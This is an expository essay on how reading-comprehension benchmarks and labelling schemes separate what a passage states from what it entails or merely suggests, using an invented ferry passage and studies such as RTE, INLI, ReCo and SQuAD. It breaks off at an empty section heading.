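# Whether question-answering models distinguish what a passage says from what it implies

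## What a passage says, what it implies, and what it means to tell them apart

In reading comprehension, a standard task for language models, the model receives a passage and a question and has to answer from the passage. People set a chatbot much the same task when they paste in a contract or a medical leaflet and ask about its contents. Some answers appear in the passage more or less word for word, while others have to be inferred. A model can get both kinds right without showing the user which kind it has given.

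Researchers pose the task in three formats, and the format limits what a test can reveal. In extractive question answering, the model must copy a span of words from the passage. Finding the right span may take some inference, but the model cannot express a conclusion that the passage doesn't put into words. In multiple choice, the model picks from options written beforehand. An option can express such a conclusion, but the model's choice doesn't show whether it found the answer in the passage or inferred it. In free-text answering, the model writes its own reply. Only this format lets it write "probably" or "the passage doesn't give this", but it is also the hardest of the three to grade.

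### Four categories and a test

An invented passage shows where the differences lie:

> The last ferry to Anselm is due to leave at 9 p.m. On Friday Mara reached the quay at 9.10 p.m. Some of the other travellers were still in the café. She took a room at the inn and phoned her sister to put dinner off until the next day.

The answer to "When is the last ferry due to leave?" is *stated* because the passage says, in its own words, that the ferry is due to leave at nine in the evening. A close paraphrase, such as "the final boat is scheduled for 9 p.m.", would also count as stated.

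The passage doesn't directly say that Mara reached the quay after the ferry was due to leave, but this follows from the two times it gives. Such an answer is *entailed*, meaning that the passage does not state it but it must be true if the passage is true.

Did Mara miss the ferry? Nearly every reader will think so. She came late, she took a room for the night and she put dinner off. Yet the passage could be true from beginning to end without her having missed anything, so this answer is only *suggested*. "Implied" covers both the entailed and the suggested. The age of Mara's sister, finally, is *not given*: the passage neither states nor implies it, and does not rule any particular age out. (It does rule some things out, for instance that Mara reached the quay on Friday at 9.30 and no earlier.)

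Psychologists make much the same distinction between certain and likely inferences under other names. In the lecture notes *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 12*, Langston calls them logical and pragmatic inferences. If Todd has six apples and gives three to Susan, we can safely make the logical inference that he has three left. The inference that an egg broke when Todd dropped it is pragmatic, because the egg probably broke but may not have.

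A strong suggestion can feel as certain as a logical consequence, so intuition is a poor guide to telling them apart. The cancellation test helps by adding a sentence that denies the inference and checking whether the longer text could still be true. Suppose the ferry passage continued, "The ferry was late that evening, and a storm then kept it in port." Mara would not have missed the ferry, because it was still at the quay when she arrived and never sailed. The original sentences could all still be true, and her room at the inn would make just as much sense, so the passage only suggested that she missed the ferry. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (Maraver, Lapa and colleagues, 2021) describes the same check as joining the denial on with "but not", as in a karate champion can hit a cinder block but not break it.

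| Claim | Added sentence | Could the whole text be true? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last ferry is due to leave at nine in the evening | "The last ferry is due to leave at ten." | No | Stated |
| Mara reached the quay after the ferry was due to leave | "When she reached the quay, the ferry was not yet due to leave." | No | Entailed |
| Mara missed the ferry | "The ferry was late that evening, and a storm then kept it in port." | Yes | Suggested |
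| Not all the other travellers were in the café | "Indeed, all of them were." | Yes | Suggested |
| Mara's sister is over forty | "Her sister is thirty." | Yes | Not given |

As the table shows, the test only separates claims that must be true from claims that need not be. It cannot separate suggested claims from claims that are not given, because denying either kind leaves the text consistent. To tell those apart, someone has to judge whether an ordinary reader would take the claim as likely. The test also cannot separate stated claims from entailed ones, which requires comparing the claim's wording with the passage's. People can disagree about where to draw the line in both judgements.

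### Implicature, presupposition and bridging

The test goes back to the philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988). He was the first to study systematically how a speaker's meaning can differ from the meaning of the sentence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*. In the entry's opening example, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies, "I have to work." Barb means that she is not going, but she has not said it. Grice called what she conveys this way an *implicature*. She could have cancelled it by adding that she might be able to leave early.

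"Some" is the textbook case. A speaker who says that some athletes smoke usually conveys that not all of them do, yet can add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction. The chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill explaining this in 1867, before Grice: if I tell you that I saw some of your children today, you may infer that I did not see them all, because I would most likely have told you if I had. Mill added that I must have known whether the children I saw were all of them. The inference changes without that condition, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she answers that some do, which conveys that she doesn't know about the rest. In the ferry passage, "some of the other travellers were still in the café" suggests that others had gone elsewhere only if the reader supposes that the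 narrator knew where everybody was.

Grice listed six characteristics of such implicatures. Gergely Bottyan, in an overview of the theory, argues that only cancellability works as a practical criterion. Another of the encyclopedia's examples shows why the test needs care. "Tom's age is 67, but I don't know if that is prime" is coherent, even though the first clause entails that Tom's age is prime, because the speaker admits ignorance without denying anything. Anyone applying the test has to add an outright denial and then ask whether all the sentences could be true together, regardless of how natural they sound. A labeller who doesn't know that 67 is prime will get this example wrong.

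An implicature is something a speaker or writer means. Whoever wrote the ferry passage presumably meant readers to gather that Mara missed the boat. Readers may also gather things the writer never had in mind, perhaps that Mara was annoyed. The category "suggested" includes both, because a person labelling test questions has only the passage and can't check what the writer intended. The distinction between what is said and what is suggested determines who is responsible for a mistake. If Barb did not have to work, she lied to Alan. If she did have to work but was going to the party anyway, she misled him without saying anything false. Similarly, if the ferry was late and stayed in port, no sentence in the passage is false, but the answer "Mara missed the ferry" is.

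A passage can also convey something it doesn't state through *presupposition*, which is what a sentence takes for granted. "Have you cheated again?" presupposes an earlier offence, and answering just yes or no doesn't reject that assumption. In the ferry passage, "her sister" presupposes that Mara has a sister, "still" that the travellers were in the café before she arrived, and "put dinner off" that there was a dinner to put off. A presupposition usually survives negation, so "Mara did not phone her sister" still suggests that she has one. The negative sentence allows the presupposition to be cancelled ("she didn't phone her sister, because she hasn't got one"), but the plain affirmative sentence in the passage does not. Denying that Mara has a sister would contradict that sentence, so her having one counts as entailed.

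Readers also make inferences to connect one sentence with the next. The simplest links depend on a pronoun or a synonym. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* gives the example of children who take a dog for a walk, after which "it", "the hound" or "the animal" runs off. Skilled adults make such links as they read, apparently with little effort. Readers make this kind of link when they decide that the "she" who took a room is Mara.

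Others require the reader to invent more. Clark (1975), in *Bridging*, traced them to an understanding between speaker and listener about which information in a sentence is already familiar and which is new. Clark and Sengul (1979), in *In search of referents for nouns and pronouns*, set out the steps. The reader works out from the form of the sentence which part is supposed to be familiar, then searches memory for what it refers to. If the search fails, the reader adds "a plausible bridging assumption" that supplies the missing thing, and attaches the new information to that. The passage mentions "the inn" without having introduced one, so readers assume an inn and put it near the quay. They also need a reason for the phone call. The obvious one is that the sister was expecting Mara in Anselm that night and Mara could no longer get there, though no sentence puts the sister in Anselm. Much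 of the confidence that Mara missed her boat comes from this assumption, which readers work back to from the last sentence, and much less comes from the ten minutes.

### What readers remember

People make these inferences so readily that they often cannot tell afterwards which content they read and which they supplied. *The constructive process of memory for sentences and pictures* (Pezdek, 1975) reviews a classic experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972). People heard sentences such as one in which a painter stood on a platform and a boy sat under him. In a later recognition test, they could not distinguish this from a sentence in which the boy sat under "it", the platform, which describes the same scene. Other listeners heard that the painter stood *near* the platform, so the boy could be under the painter without being under the platform. These listeners recognised the altered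 sentence as new.

That result may be less reliable than its standing in the literature suggests. FORRT's *Sentence memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists one attempt to replicate it, which Rachev made in 2025 using Bulgarian materials. Rachev did not find the significant interaction reported in the original study, and the catalogue classes the outcome as uninformative.

Johnson, Bransford and Solomon (1973) tested inferences that were merely likely. Their participants read that John was trying to fix a bird house and was pounding the nail when his father came out to help. They were later at least as likely to "recognise" a sentence saying that John was using a hammer as sentences they had really read. A control group read the same story with "looking for the nail" instead of "pounding the nail". They recognised the genuine sentences about as often but accepted the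 hammer sentence significantly less often, which shows that the verb was responsible for the false recognition, rather than a tendency to accept any sentence about carpentry.

Recent studies have also found the effect with likely inferences. Maraver and colleagues showed 120 people sixty Portuguese sentences like the karate-champion one for four and a half seconds each, and later gave them the sentences back with the critical word missing. Participants who were told to memorise the sentences, and who did a sum after each one, filled the gap with the original word or a synonym 20 per cent of the time and with the inference ("broke" for "hit") 49 per cent of the time. Participants who instead pictured each scene, and had a blank pause in place of the sum, did better, giving the original word or a synonym 41 per cent of the time and the inference 36 per cent. Riven and de Almeida (2021), in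 *Context Breeds False Memories for Indeterminate Sentences*, found something similar with a smaller gap in the wording. After a story about reading, people who had heard "Lisa began the book" were as likely to recognise "Lisa began reading the book" as the sentence they had heard, and were as confident about it.

One explanation is Kintsch's 1974 proposal that readers process and store an inference whether or not the text states it, so little in memory would mark which items came from the page. Spiro and Esposito (1977), in *Superficial Processing of Explicit Inferences in Text*, argued nearly the opposite, that readers take a predictable statement for granted and hardly store it because they know they can infer it again later. Their students read that a karate champion hit a block and that the block broke. For some, a later page added that he had quarrelled with his wife beforehand and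 could not concentrate. These students made more errors about the block than students who read about the quarrel first. They denied that the story had mentioned whether the block broke, or they remembered reading that it had not broken. On a six-point scale, they were about as sure of those false memories (5.06) as of their correct answers (5.37). The samples were small, about two dozen students per experiment, but a second experiment found a similar effect, and the difference largely disappeared when the questions came right after each story.

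People take inferences for statements, and they also take statements for things the text never mentioned. Whether taking an inference for a statement counts as an error depends on the task. *Attentional Competition and Semantic Integration in Low- and High-Span Readers* declines to call inferences that appear in recall "intrusions", on the ground that they are a sign of successful comprehension. That is reasonable as an account of reading, but such inferences can be a problem when the reader is a witness or is summarising a document for someone who will act on it.

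These findings also apply to models only to a limited extent, because the participants were working from memory. Spiro and Esposito forbade theirs to turn back a page. A model usually has the whole passage in its input when it answers, and could in principle check it.

### Answering, labelling and marking

The question of whether a model can distinguish what a passage says from what it implies conflates three abilities, and testing one does not test the others.

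Answering is the ability to get both kinds of question right, such as when the ferry is due to leave and whether Mara missed it. People are good at this. In *Context and working memory capacity affect the processing of written irony*, an eye-tracking study with Chinese texts, readers correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about what the text had contained and 89 per cent of those that needed an inference. Together with the memory experiments, such figures suggest that people can answer well with a poor sense of where their answers came from. A reader can score very well without keeping the words on the page separate from their own conclusions. There is no obvious reason why a model could not do the same.

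Labelling is the ability to classify an answer correctly, when asked, as stated in the passage or inferred from it. For example, a model might be asked whether the passage states that Mara missed the ferry or whether this is an inference. A model can answer a question correctly but label the answer wrongly. It can also answer wrongly, for instance that Mara caught the boat, and correctly label that answer as its own inference. A model that labelled an answer "stated" whenever its words appeared in the passage would be right much of the time. It would be wrong about "Mara reached the inn at nine", which the passage does not state, although it contains every word.

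Marking is the ability, or perhaps the habit, of showing the difference without being asked. Suppose a user wants to know why Mara took a room at the inn. "Because she missed the last ferry" presents a good guess as a fact. "The passage doesn't give a reason, but she arrived ten minutes after the last ferry was due to leave, so she had probably missed it" makes the same guess and shows the basis for it. Marking is the ability that matters to users who haven't read the passage, because they have no reason to suspect that an answer is inferred. A model may label flawlessly and never mark, for example because its instructions call for short answers. Putting "probably" before every claim, including the ferry time that the passage states, isn't marking either, because it doesn't show which claims are inferred.

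Marking is harder than it looks because it depends on both whether the passage states the claim and how certain the claim is. The passage doesn't state that Mara arrived after the ferry was due to leave, but this certainly follows from what it does state. An answer would be too cautious if it hedged this claim, and wrong about the wording if it quoted the passage as saying it.

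## Deciding which questions count as stated and which as implied

To test whether a model answers, labels or marks stated and implied questions correctly, researchers need questions that people have already sorted into those two groups. They have to choose a sorting rule, because several have been published and they sort the same question differently. "Mara missed the ferry" is a correct inference under some rules and an unsupported claim under others, so the choice of rule alone can determine whether a model gains or loses a point for that answer.

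### Four labelling rules

One rule comes from the textbook *Teaching Reading Comprehension* (Pearson and Johnson, 1978), which sorts pairs of question and answer instead of questions alone. A pair is *textually explicit* if the text contains both parts and its wording links them. It is *textually implicit* if the text contains both but the reader has to infer the link, and *scriptally implicit* if the answer comes from the reader's own knowledge of how such situations usually go. Two answers to the same question can therefore belong to different groups. For example, when asked why Mara took a room, one reader might reply that she had put dinner off until the next day, which is in the text, while another might infer that she was stranded.

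Researchers in language technology took a different approach in Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a series of challenges that began in the mid-2000s. A system decides whether a statement, called the hypothesis, follows from a text. Most researchers now call the task natural language inference (NLI) and add a label for hypotheses that the text contradicts. The RTE rule is looser than the strict sense of "entailed" given earlier. A text entails a hypothesis if a typical person would infer from the text that the hypothesis is true, as restated in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019). The guidelines for the first challenge told annotators to accept an inference that was "very probable (but not completely certain)" (quoted in Poliak, 2020, *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*).

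One of Poliak's examples shows how easy the looser rule is to miss. The text reports that Kessler's team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, and the official label for "Kessler's team interviewed more than 60,000 adults" is entailment. But if the team interviewed a thousand people twice, the text is true but the hypothesis is false. The rule does exclude facts that a reader merely happens to know. A text describing Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany does not entail that he is a Wimbledon champion, even though he is one.

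Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, divided entailment into two kinds. They kept the usual NLI definition, under which a passage entails whatever is "definitely correct" given its content. An *explicit entailment* follows directly from the words and syntax, including through synonyms, paraphrases, pronouns and bridging. An *implied entailment* takes a further mental step, such as reasoning logically or drawing on world knowledge or an understanding of conversation or figurative language. They acknowledge in a footnote that this category combines implicatures with entailments that go beyond the explicit content. Their dataset, Implied NLI (INLI), has 10,000 passages and 40,000 hypotheses labelled as explicit, implied, neutral or contradiction. Google's Gemini-Pro model wrote most of the text, starting from existing collections of indirect answers and social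 norms.

Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, used two scales in place of a single division. *Evidence scope* records whether a reader needs one sentence or several to judge a statement, or whether the passage gives insufficient evidence. *Transformation level* records how far the statement's wording is from the evidence:

- *Word matching*: the same content words in the same order.
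- *Transformed word matching*: the same content words in a different order.
- *Paraphrasing*: different words in the same order.
- *Transformed paraphrasing*: different words in a different order.
- *Inference*: no rewording or reordering of the evidence produces the statement.

When the evidence spans several sentences, they ignore word order and use only word matching, paraphrasing and inference. Their dataset, ReCo, applies both scales to statements from English exams for Chinese students. In their example passage, a girl called Mia wins a baking competition. The statement that her speciality was a chocolate cake counts as word matching, while "Mia's cake was better than the other contestants' cakes" counts as an inference from the sentence about the judges' praise and her first place.

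### The ferry questions under each rule

The table applies each rule to six claims about the ferry passage. The first column of labels uses the four categories from the previous section.

| Claim | Category | Pearson and Johnson | RTE | INLI | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last ferry is due to leave at nine | Stated | Textually explicit | True | Explicit | One sentence, word matching |
| Mara took a room at the inn | Stated, if replacing "she" with "Mara" counts as close paraphrase | Explicit or textually implicit | True | Explicit | Several sentences, word matching |
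| Mara reached the quay after the ferry was due to leave | Entailed | Textually implicit | True | Implied | Several sentences, inference |
| Mara missed the ferry | Suggested | Scriptally implicit | True | Implied; neutral on a strict reading | Several sentences, inference; insufficient evidence on a strict reading |
| The inn is near the quay | Suggested | Scriptally implicit | Borderline | Explicit, if bridging counts; neutral on a strict reading | Inference or insufficient evidence |
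| Mara's sister is over forty | Not given | No category | Not true | Neutral | Insufficient evidence |

A single pronoun can make it hard to decide whether an answer is stated or implied. The passage says that "she" took a room, and Havaldar and colleagues treat working out who "she" is as part of reading the explicit text. Hwang and colleagues count the evidence as a single sentence if the pronoun refers to someone whom the passage mentions often and the reader can readily identify, and as several sentences if the reader has to look back. The passage names Mara only once, two sentences earlier, so the evidence here seems to count as several sentences. In one ReCo item, a character called Sadness replies that she needs to be by herself, and the annotators also counted the preceding sentence as evidence because it shows who is speaking.

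More strangely, a rule that counts all bridging as explicit could group the claim that the inn is near the quay with the ferry's departure time, because the inn's location is a bridging assumption. Havaldar and colleagues may have had only simpler cases in mind, but their definition doesn't exclude this one.

Unless the labeller insists on certainty, RTE, INLI and ReCo also don't separate what must be true (that Mara arrived after nine) from what is merely likely (that she missed the boat). Pearson and Johnson's scheme labels these two claims differently because the second draws on what the reader knows about ferries, not because it is less certain. Outside knowledge and uncertainty often go together, but not always. For example, a reader needs outside knowledge to conclude that a person who died in 1950 did not vote in 1960, but that conclusion is not merely probable.

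### Whether to keep certain and likely inferences apart

In 2005, soon after the first RTE challenge, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected that it grouped different kinds of inference under one label. According to Poliak, they preferred the name "textual inference" because the examples often required world knowledge and implicatures as well as entailments. Some of the implicatures were conventional, meaning that they belong to a particular word, as "but" conveys a contrast. Zaenen and colleagues wanted annotators to record each kind of inference separately, partly for fairness. In their view, language systems "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world", though they do have to cope with inferences from text.

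In 2006, Christopher Manning of Stanford University defended relying on ordinary readers' judgements. He thought "entailment" was a poor name for the task, but considered the looser standard right because useful systems need it. For example, a customer who complains that a music player regularly skips has presumably set it up and can hear music through it. A company's support system should draw that conclusion, even though someone else might have set the player up. Manning also argued that readers recognise a reasonable inference when they see one, and that theoretical categories are hard to apply to real sentences.

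Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied the same year in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding* that they had not proposed excluding implicatures or world knowledge. A dataset can include every kind of inference readers make and still label each one by kind.

In early 2006, Stanford University annotators, including Manning, relabelled questions from a pilot study. The original labels recorded whether an answer was strict or merely plausible, and whether it depended on language or on knowledge of the world. The Stanford group kept the first distinction but dropped the second because it found many cases uncertain. Annotators aimed for the answer that a normal reader would reach, and chose from "yes", "likely", "unknown", "unlikely" and "no", where "likely" meant extremely likely.

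One passage reported that the Paulsons celebrated their 25th anniversary on 14 June 2004, and the question was whether they had married on Flag Day, which is 14 June. The answer was "likely" because, according to the guidelines, the sentence could have ended "even though their anniversary was actually on June 13", which would cancel the implication.

Two people independently labelled each of 356 questions and chose the same one of the five labels for 71 per cent of them. Raw agreement can be misleading because people agree on some items by luck, so researchers usually report *kappa*, which corrects for this:

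kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.61 on the five-label task. When the group merged "yes" with "likely" and combined the other three labels, as the RTE rule does, agreement rose to 89 per cent. Chance would produce about 51 per cent, so kappa was 0.78. The group took this to suggest that people agree more on the RTE judgement than on other natural groupings.

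The advantage is smaller than it looks, because two labels leave less room for disagreement than five. A fairer comparison also uses two groups but separates "yes" from everything else, which gives a kappa of about 0.73 when calculated from the published counts. Annotators were therefore only slightly worse at separating certain answers from likely ones than at separating likely answers from unknown ones. They found the middle category hardest. Of the 100 questions that at least one annotator labelled "likely", both chose that label for only 31, compared with 108 of 153 for "yes".

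Zaenen and colleagues had the better case for testing whether a model distinguishes what a passage says from what it implies, because pooled labels erase part of that distinction. Manning's standard is still needed for deciding what a passage suggests, since only readers can judge that. In practice, the two can be used together. Stanford University researchers later went through RTE items officially labelled TRUE and tagged some "Entailed" and others only "Plausible", for instance where the reader had to equate "appeared" with "scored a bit part".

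### Testing the published examples

INLI's definition requires an implied answer to be "definitely correct", and the cancellation test can show whether the published examples meet that standard. In one passage, a hush falls over an elegant restaurant as a group of laughing diners begin to throw mashed potatoes and bread rolls, splattering the people around them. The dataset gives "The other diners were shocked by the inappropriate food fight" as an implied entailment. The passage could continue, "Nobody was shocked. The restaurant held a food fight every Friday, and the regulars always fell silent for the first throw." The whole text could still be true, so the original passage only suggests that the diners were shocked. Havaldar and colleagues explain the inference by saying that a hush falls over a room when something shocking happens, but a room can also fall silent for other reasons.

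The same passage comes with the neutral hypothesis that the diners had never witnessed such a big food fight. A writer could add a sentence denying this as easily as one denying the shock. The two hypotheses differ in how likely a reader would find them.

In another example, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party and Sophie replies, "I am too tired." The implied entailment is that Sophie would prefer not to attend. But the text would remain consistent if it added, "Sophie longed to go, but she could hardly stand." Havaldar and colleagues class this step as logical reasoning from the premise that a tired person would not attend a social event. That premise has many exceptions, and it concerns what Sophie will do rather than what she would prefer.

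Even an answer labelled explicit can go beyond what the passage says. In one passage, Alex is in a grocery shop, curses himself for forgetting to bring a bag and tells the clerk that he needs to buy one. The dataset's explicit entailment is "Alex needs to purchase a bag for his groceries." But the passage reports only what Alex told the clerk, and he might not have needed a bag if his shopping would have fitted in his coat pockets. The explicit hypothesis for Diane's party avoids this problem by keeping the attribution: "Sophie claims to be too tired." Reported speech often causes such problems. *What's That Supposed to Mean?*, a dissertation on how readers interpret text, examines what people conclude when a Mr Fournier accuses the bank Paribas of planning to pay for a takeover by selling parts of the company. Its explanation draws on context and world knowledge as well as the meanings of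 the words.

Most readers would accept the inferences in the INLI examples, but the examples fit the annotators' instructions better than the formal definition, because the instructions required only that a reader could "reasonably" infer the hypothesis. INLI's "implied" label therefore covers both entailed and suggested answers, so a score on INLI doesn't show whether a model can tell the two apart.

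ReCo has much the same problem. Its definition of insufficient evidence covers passages that cannot "definitively confirm or refute" a statement. Yet Hwang and colleagues label the claim that Mia's success encouraged her to consider becoming a professional baker "inference". The passage says that she won and that she started thinking about culinary school, and both could be true even if an aunt had suggested culinary school to her.

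### What annotator agreement allows

INLI's six authors checked the dataset's labels themselves. They first labelled 16 practice pairs and discussed their answers. Three of them then labelled each of 200 pairs, 50 for each label. Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure for more than two annotators, was 0.711. That is similar to the figures for other NLI datasets, but below the 0.8 that the Stanford group described as the usual minimum for good reliability. The majority agreed with the dataset's label for 93.5 per cent of the pairs, including 96 per cent of the explicit ones and 94 per cent of the implied ones.

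These figures show that specialists who have discussed a definition can apply it fairly consistently, but not that ordinary readers would choose the same labels or that an answer most people accept must be true. Havaldar and colleagues warn that readers from other cultures may disagree with some of the social inferences. The sample is also small. With 47 of 50 implied labels confirmed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84 to 98 per cent, so faulty labels could explain a difference of a few points between a model's scores on explicit and implied items.

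Two authors also sorted 80 entailments from older datasets into implicit and explicit. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.768 overall but ranged from 0.667 on one dataset to 0.875 on another. Agreement evidently depends on the texts as well as on the rule.

ReCo's three annotators had experience tutoring for English exams or writing test questions. At least two of them chose the same label for 86.41 per cent of 898 statements, and all three did for 53.23 per cent. These are raw percentages, so they are not comparable with kappa. The task was also harder than INLI's, because annotators had more labels to choose from and had to write a corrected version of each false statement before judging the wording.

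Hwang and colleagues discarded the statements that all three annotators labeled differently, which left 776. They settled the remaining disagreements themselves by going back to the passages and the annotators' reasons. Judging from the published percentages, they must have done this for nearly 300 statements, almost two in five of those they kept. These steps probably improved the final labels. But without its most disputed statements, the dataset is of little use for measuring how a model handles the borderline between paraphrase and inference.

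Some disagreement would remain even if annotators were more careful. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) groups the causes under uncertainty in what a sentence means, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' behaviour. In one example, the text says that some of the most authentic papyrus is sold at a place called the Pharaonic Village, and the hypothesis is that authentic papyrus is sold only there. Annotators who take "some" to mean "not all" reject the hypothesis, while those who allow that "some" might mean "all" can accept it. In another example, the label depends on whether "technological advances" covers advances in electronics. Better guidelines could settle how to treat "some", but annotators would often still have to judge whether two phrases are close enough to count as paraphrases.

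### A labelling procedure

The following procedure uses the four categories and records enough detail for other researchers to regroup the questions under a different rule.

1. Write the answer as a complete statement, and keep any attribution. "Alex told the clerk that he needed a bag" and "Alex needed a bag" are different claims and may get different labels.
2. Apply the cancellation test to the statement. If the text could not be true with the denial added, the answer is stated or entailed. If it could, go to step 4.
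3. Look for the words that give the answer. Label it *stated* if a sentence gives it directly or in close paraphrase, and treat a pronoun as the name it replaces if only one person or thing fits. Otherwise label it *entailed* and write down the steps that lead to it. Doing the denial first catches false paraphrases, such as "60,000 adults" for "60,000 interviews".
4. Deny the opposite in the same way. If the passage rules the statement out, set the question aside as contradicted. Otherwise show the passage to several readers who don't know the intended label, and ask whether it leads them to think the statement very likely. Fix the required majority beforehand, for example four readers out of five. Label the answer *suggested* if it reaches that majority and *not given* if it does not.
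5. Record which sentences the answer depends on, and whether reaching it took a pronoun, arithmetic, a bridging assumption or knowledge of the world. Anyone can later merge "entailed" and "suggested" to match the RTE rule, but nobody can separate them again if the dataset records only "implied".
6. Have at least two people label every question independently, and keep their original labels. Report agreement for each category as well as overall, because a good overall figure can hide poor agreement on "suggested". Keep the disputed questions in a separate set and report models' results on them separately.

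## Choosing a benchmark that separates lookup from inference

Writing and labelling questions is laborious, so most researchers start from a published benchmark, a fixed collection of passages, questions and answers with a scoring rule. To separate lookup from inference, a benchmark needs many questions of each kind and a label on every question showing which kind it is. The best-known reading benchmarks came without such labels, so the main evidence about their questions comes from hand counts, in which people sorted a sample by how a reader would reach the answer.

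### How much inference the early benchmarks contain

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) by paying online workers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight each answer in the paragraph. The dataset has 107,785 questions. The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting.

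*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) went further to keep the questions from echoing the text. Its question writers saw only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, and other workers then looked for the answers in the full article. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains nearly 98,000 multiple-choice questions that teachers in China wrote for the English exams of students aged 12 to 18.

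Trischler and colleagues sorted 1,000 questions from NewsQA and 1,000 from SQuAD by hand. Lai and colleagues had paid workers sort 500 RACE questions into nearly the same categories:

| How a reader reaches the answer | SQuAD | NewsQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching: the question's key words appear right beside the answer | 39.8% | 32.7% | 15.8% |
| Paraphrase: one sentence rewords or entails the question | 34.3% | 27.0% | 19.2% |
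| Inference from a single sentence | 8.6% | 13.2% | 33.4% |
| Inference across several sentences | 11.9% | 20.7% | 25.8% |
| Ambiguous, or not enough information | 5.4% | 6.4% | 5.8% |

About a fifth of SQuAD questions, a third of NewsQA questions and three-fifths of RACE questions require inference. These shares are rough. When Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 SQuAD questions themselves, they found that every question differed from its answer sentence in wording or syntax, and their scheme had no category for plain word matching.

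The inference rows also mix what a passage entails with what it only suggests. One RACE passage gives a park's hours as 8 am to 5 pm, and the question asks how many hours a day the park is open. The answer, nine, follows by arithmetic. Another passage describes how Rowland Hill thought of the postage stamp while standing in an English village, and how the government accepted his plan. A question asks where the first stamp was made, and the correct option is "in England". But the passage would still be true if a printer in France had made the stamp. Because the other options are America, Alice and 1910, a student can choose correctly without noticing that the passage doesn't establish where the stamp was made.

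### Why copied answers favour lookup

When the answer must be a span of the passage, a model can often find it by picking a phrase of the right type from the sentence most like the question. For example, the first sentence of the ferry passage shares almost every important word with the question "When is the last ferry to Anselm due to leave?" and contains only one time.

Trischler and colleagues measured how far such matching goes. Their method gives each sentence S a score:

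score(S) = the sum of the weights of all words that S shares with the question

The method gives a word more weight if it appears in fewer of the article's sentences, so sharing "Anselm" with the question counts for more than sharing "the". It then picks the sentence with the highest score. Without analysing grammar or meaning, it found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4 per cent of SQuAD questions, but for only 35.4 per cent of NewsQA questions. NewsQA articles are longer, which makes the search harder, so Trischler and colleagues also tested the method on SQuAD paragraphs joined into longer texts. It still did much better on SQuAD.

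The span rule also limits the questions, because writers who have to highlight an answer will tend to avoid questions whose answers the passage only implies. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that their questions were more constrained than the interpretive ones in standardised tests. They accepted this partly because spans are easier to grade. They also wanted answers that the passage entails, unlike those in the fill-in-the-blank datasets of the time, which they described as "merely suggested by the passage".

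Finding an answer can require inference even when the answer is copied from the passage. One NewsQA question asks where Brittanee Drexel is from. The article mentions the mother of a 17-year-old student from Rochester, New York, and then refers to "Brittanee Marie Drexel's mom". The reader has to work out that both phrases refer to the same woman, but a correct span doesn't show whether the model did so. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2021) describes a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower and goes into a forest. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" seems to require connecting the climb with an escape, but a model might answer "forest" just by looking for a place.

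### SQuAD 2.0 and its planted wrong answers

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in the paragraph, so a model never needs to check whether the paragraph supports its choice. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) addressed this with SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer.

Crowdworkers for SQuAD 2.0 wrote up to five unanswerable questions for each paragraph. Each question had to refer to people or things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. Workers were shown the original SQuAD questions as inspiration, which helped make the new ones look similar. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It doesn't name the treaty, so the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no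 answer there, but a careless reader may choose the eagle act.

The planted answers misled both people and models. For each group, about half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions exactly matched the planted one. Questions that the team made unanswerable automatically, by swapping words or pairing a question with another paragraph, were much easier for models to spot.

The standard score for span answers is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

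F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. "In 1996" has an F1 score of 0.67 against the reference "1996", because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. (Trischler and colleagues, who use this example, give 0.5.) Under the stricter exact-match score, it gets zero. On an unanswerable question, a model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. The best model of 2018 averaged 66.3 out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9.

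SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can detect that an answer is missing, which is useful for catching over-inference but less useful for distinguishing kinds of missing answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that seven were actually answerable and only 24 were plain cases of missing information, such as asking who discovered a bacterium when the paragraph only says what it caused. Most of the others altered something the paragraph says. One asks whose extinction led to the decline of rainforests, when the paragraph says that the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed rainforests to spread. A good reply to that question would correct its premise, while a good reply about the bacterium would say that the passage doesn't name the discoverer. SQuAD 2.0 labels both questions "unanswerable".

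### FairytaleQA and a labelled part of RACE

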